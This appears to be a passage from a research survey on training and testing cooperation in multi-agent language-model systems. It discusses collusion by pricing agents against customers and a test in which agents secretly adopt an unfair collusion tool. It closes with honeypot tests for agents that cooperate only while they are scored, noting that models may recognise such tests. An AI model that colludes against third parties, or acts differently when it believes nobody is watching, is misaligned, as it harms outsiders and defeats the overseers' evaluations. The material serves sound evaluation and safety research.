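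Training for other purposes also affects cooperation. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of open models before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Copies of each model played each other for 200 rounds. Letting them see the last 40 rounds instead of the last two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the raw models, 8 points after training on example answers, and 11 points after further training on preferences or rewards.

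In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, with the longer history, the raw models cooperated in about 54% of decisions and the fully trained ones in about 10%. The raw models' rate hardly changed with the payoffs, and random choices would also produce a steady rate near 50%, so these models may not have understood the game. The lower rate after training therefore doesn't necessarily mean that training made the models less willing to cooperate.

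If a developer trains on a benchmark, the benchmark will become a weaker test. Mukobi and colleagues warn that overfitting could make systems look more cooperative in evaluation than they are in use, and agents in the Concordia contest did worse on held-out scenarios. The developer should keep training and test partners separate, and test the agents on at least one game they never trained on.

### The dual-use objection

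Higher cooperation scores might not benefit the world, even if they are accurate, because many of the skills they measure can also be used to cause harm. Dafoe and colleagues describe three ways this can happen.

Agents that cooperate well can harm people outside their group, as when criminals use a reputation system to deal with each other. The same skills also help with coercion, since an agent that can make believable promises can also make believable threats. And cooperation often depends on some coercion, since a contract works by exposing both sides to punishment if they break it. A developer therefore can't remove the coercive skills and keep the rest.

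Tran and Yu's pricing agents are a clear example. Matching a partner's defection, which counts as good reciprocity in the prisoner's dilemma, sustains a cartel in their market. Something similar may already have happened with simpler software. Hammond and colleagues cite research which found that, in places with two competing German petrol stations, margins rose by 28% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms.

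Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize in reply that large and widely shared gains in cooperative competence tend to be good overall. They offer three arguments. First, cooperation benefits the cooperators by definition, while harm to outsiders is a side effect that will often be smaller. Second, gains in cooperative skill add up, unlike gains in coercive skill, which tend to cancel out when everyone has them, as when two chess players both improve. Third, larger and more inclusive forms of cooperation seem to have done better over history, from single cells to trading nations.

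The second argument depends on everyone gaining the skills. In Anthropic's Project Deal, people with weaker agents got worse prices and mostly didn't notice, so the gains may be very unequal for some time. Dafoe and colleagues add that the argument works best for coercion that moves wealth around without destroying any. The historical argument is the weakest, because many large states grew by conquest, and their success doesn't show that the people they absorbed were better off.

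A more practical reply is to favour skills that help cooperation more than coercion. Dafoe and colleagues suggest favouring commitments that need everyone's consent, such as contracts, over those one side can impose. They also suggest communication that the other side is free to ignore. Both are useful additions to a training programme, but neither prevents collusion, because the members of a cartel all consent to it.

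### Measuring harm to third parties

A tester has to count the effects on people outside the game to catch collusion. Suppose two sellers each gain 2 points by keeping prices high, and their customers lose 5 points in total. The sellers' combined score rises by 4, but the total including customers falls by 1. A minimum standard for the customers' outcome is safer than a weighted sum, which could let a large enough gain for the sellers offset the customers' loss.

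*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) defines collusion by the actual harm to other agents or outsiders, as judged by the platform's operator, so a tester doesn't have to prove intent or secrecy. In a market, a simple measure of harm is how far prices rise above the competitive level. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found a rise of 22% when language-model agents had equal access to data and 7% when their access differed. The rise also shrank from 36% in markets with three agents to 3% in markets with five.

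Copies of an agent may be the best partners for a collusion test but the worst for an exploitation test, because they rarely exploit each other and may collude most easily. A tester who used only unfamiliar partners could miss a cartel that would form once competing firms all bought the same agent.

Disposition also matters, because an agent that can collude may choose not to. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which competing agents can adopt a secret tool for collusion after reading that it is unfair to the others. Both colluders must consent, and the test records the decision to adopt the tool separately from its later use. As a control, some agents get a fair tool instead, to help distinguish willing colluders from agents that would accept any tool.

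### A curriculum for cooperation

Hammond and colleagues propose training dispositions and capabilities together. An agent that trains where cooperation is rewarded is more likely to become cooperative, but it will develop complex skills only in situations that require them. It can't learn from those situations until it has mastered easier ones. They therefore suggest a curriculum, a sequence of training environments that get harder as the agent improves. The designer could vary how much the agents know about each other, how strongly they compete, and whether they can talk or make binding commitments. Software could generate many of the environments.

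An agent might train first with willing partners, then with partners that make mistakes, and then with exploiters that wait several rounds before defecting. Later stages could add customers whom the agents can harm by cooperating with each other, so that the agent also learns when not to cooperate. Tran and Yu's results suggest that the developer shouldn't stop after the first stage, because an agent may learn to cooperate there without learning to defend itself.

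Nobody seems to have tested a full curriculum of this kind on language models. The mixed training of Weis and colleagues supports varying the partners, which is one part of the curriculum, but only in the prisoner's dilemma. A curriculum doesn't remove the dual-use problem, because an agent that has learned when punishment works can use it for other ends.

Hammond and colleagues would also test agents with "honeypots", situations that imply nobody is watching and give the agent a chance to defect. These could catch an agent that learned to cooperate only while being scored. They work only if the agent doesn't recognise them as tests, which is hard to ensure because models often consider whether they are being tested.
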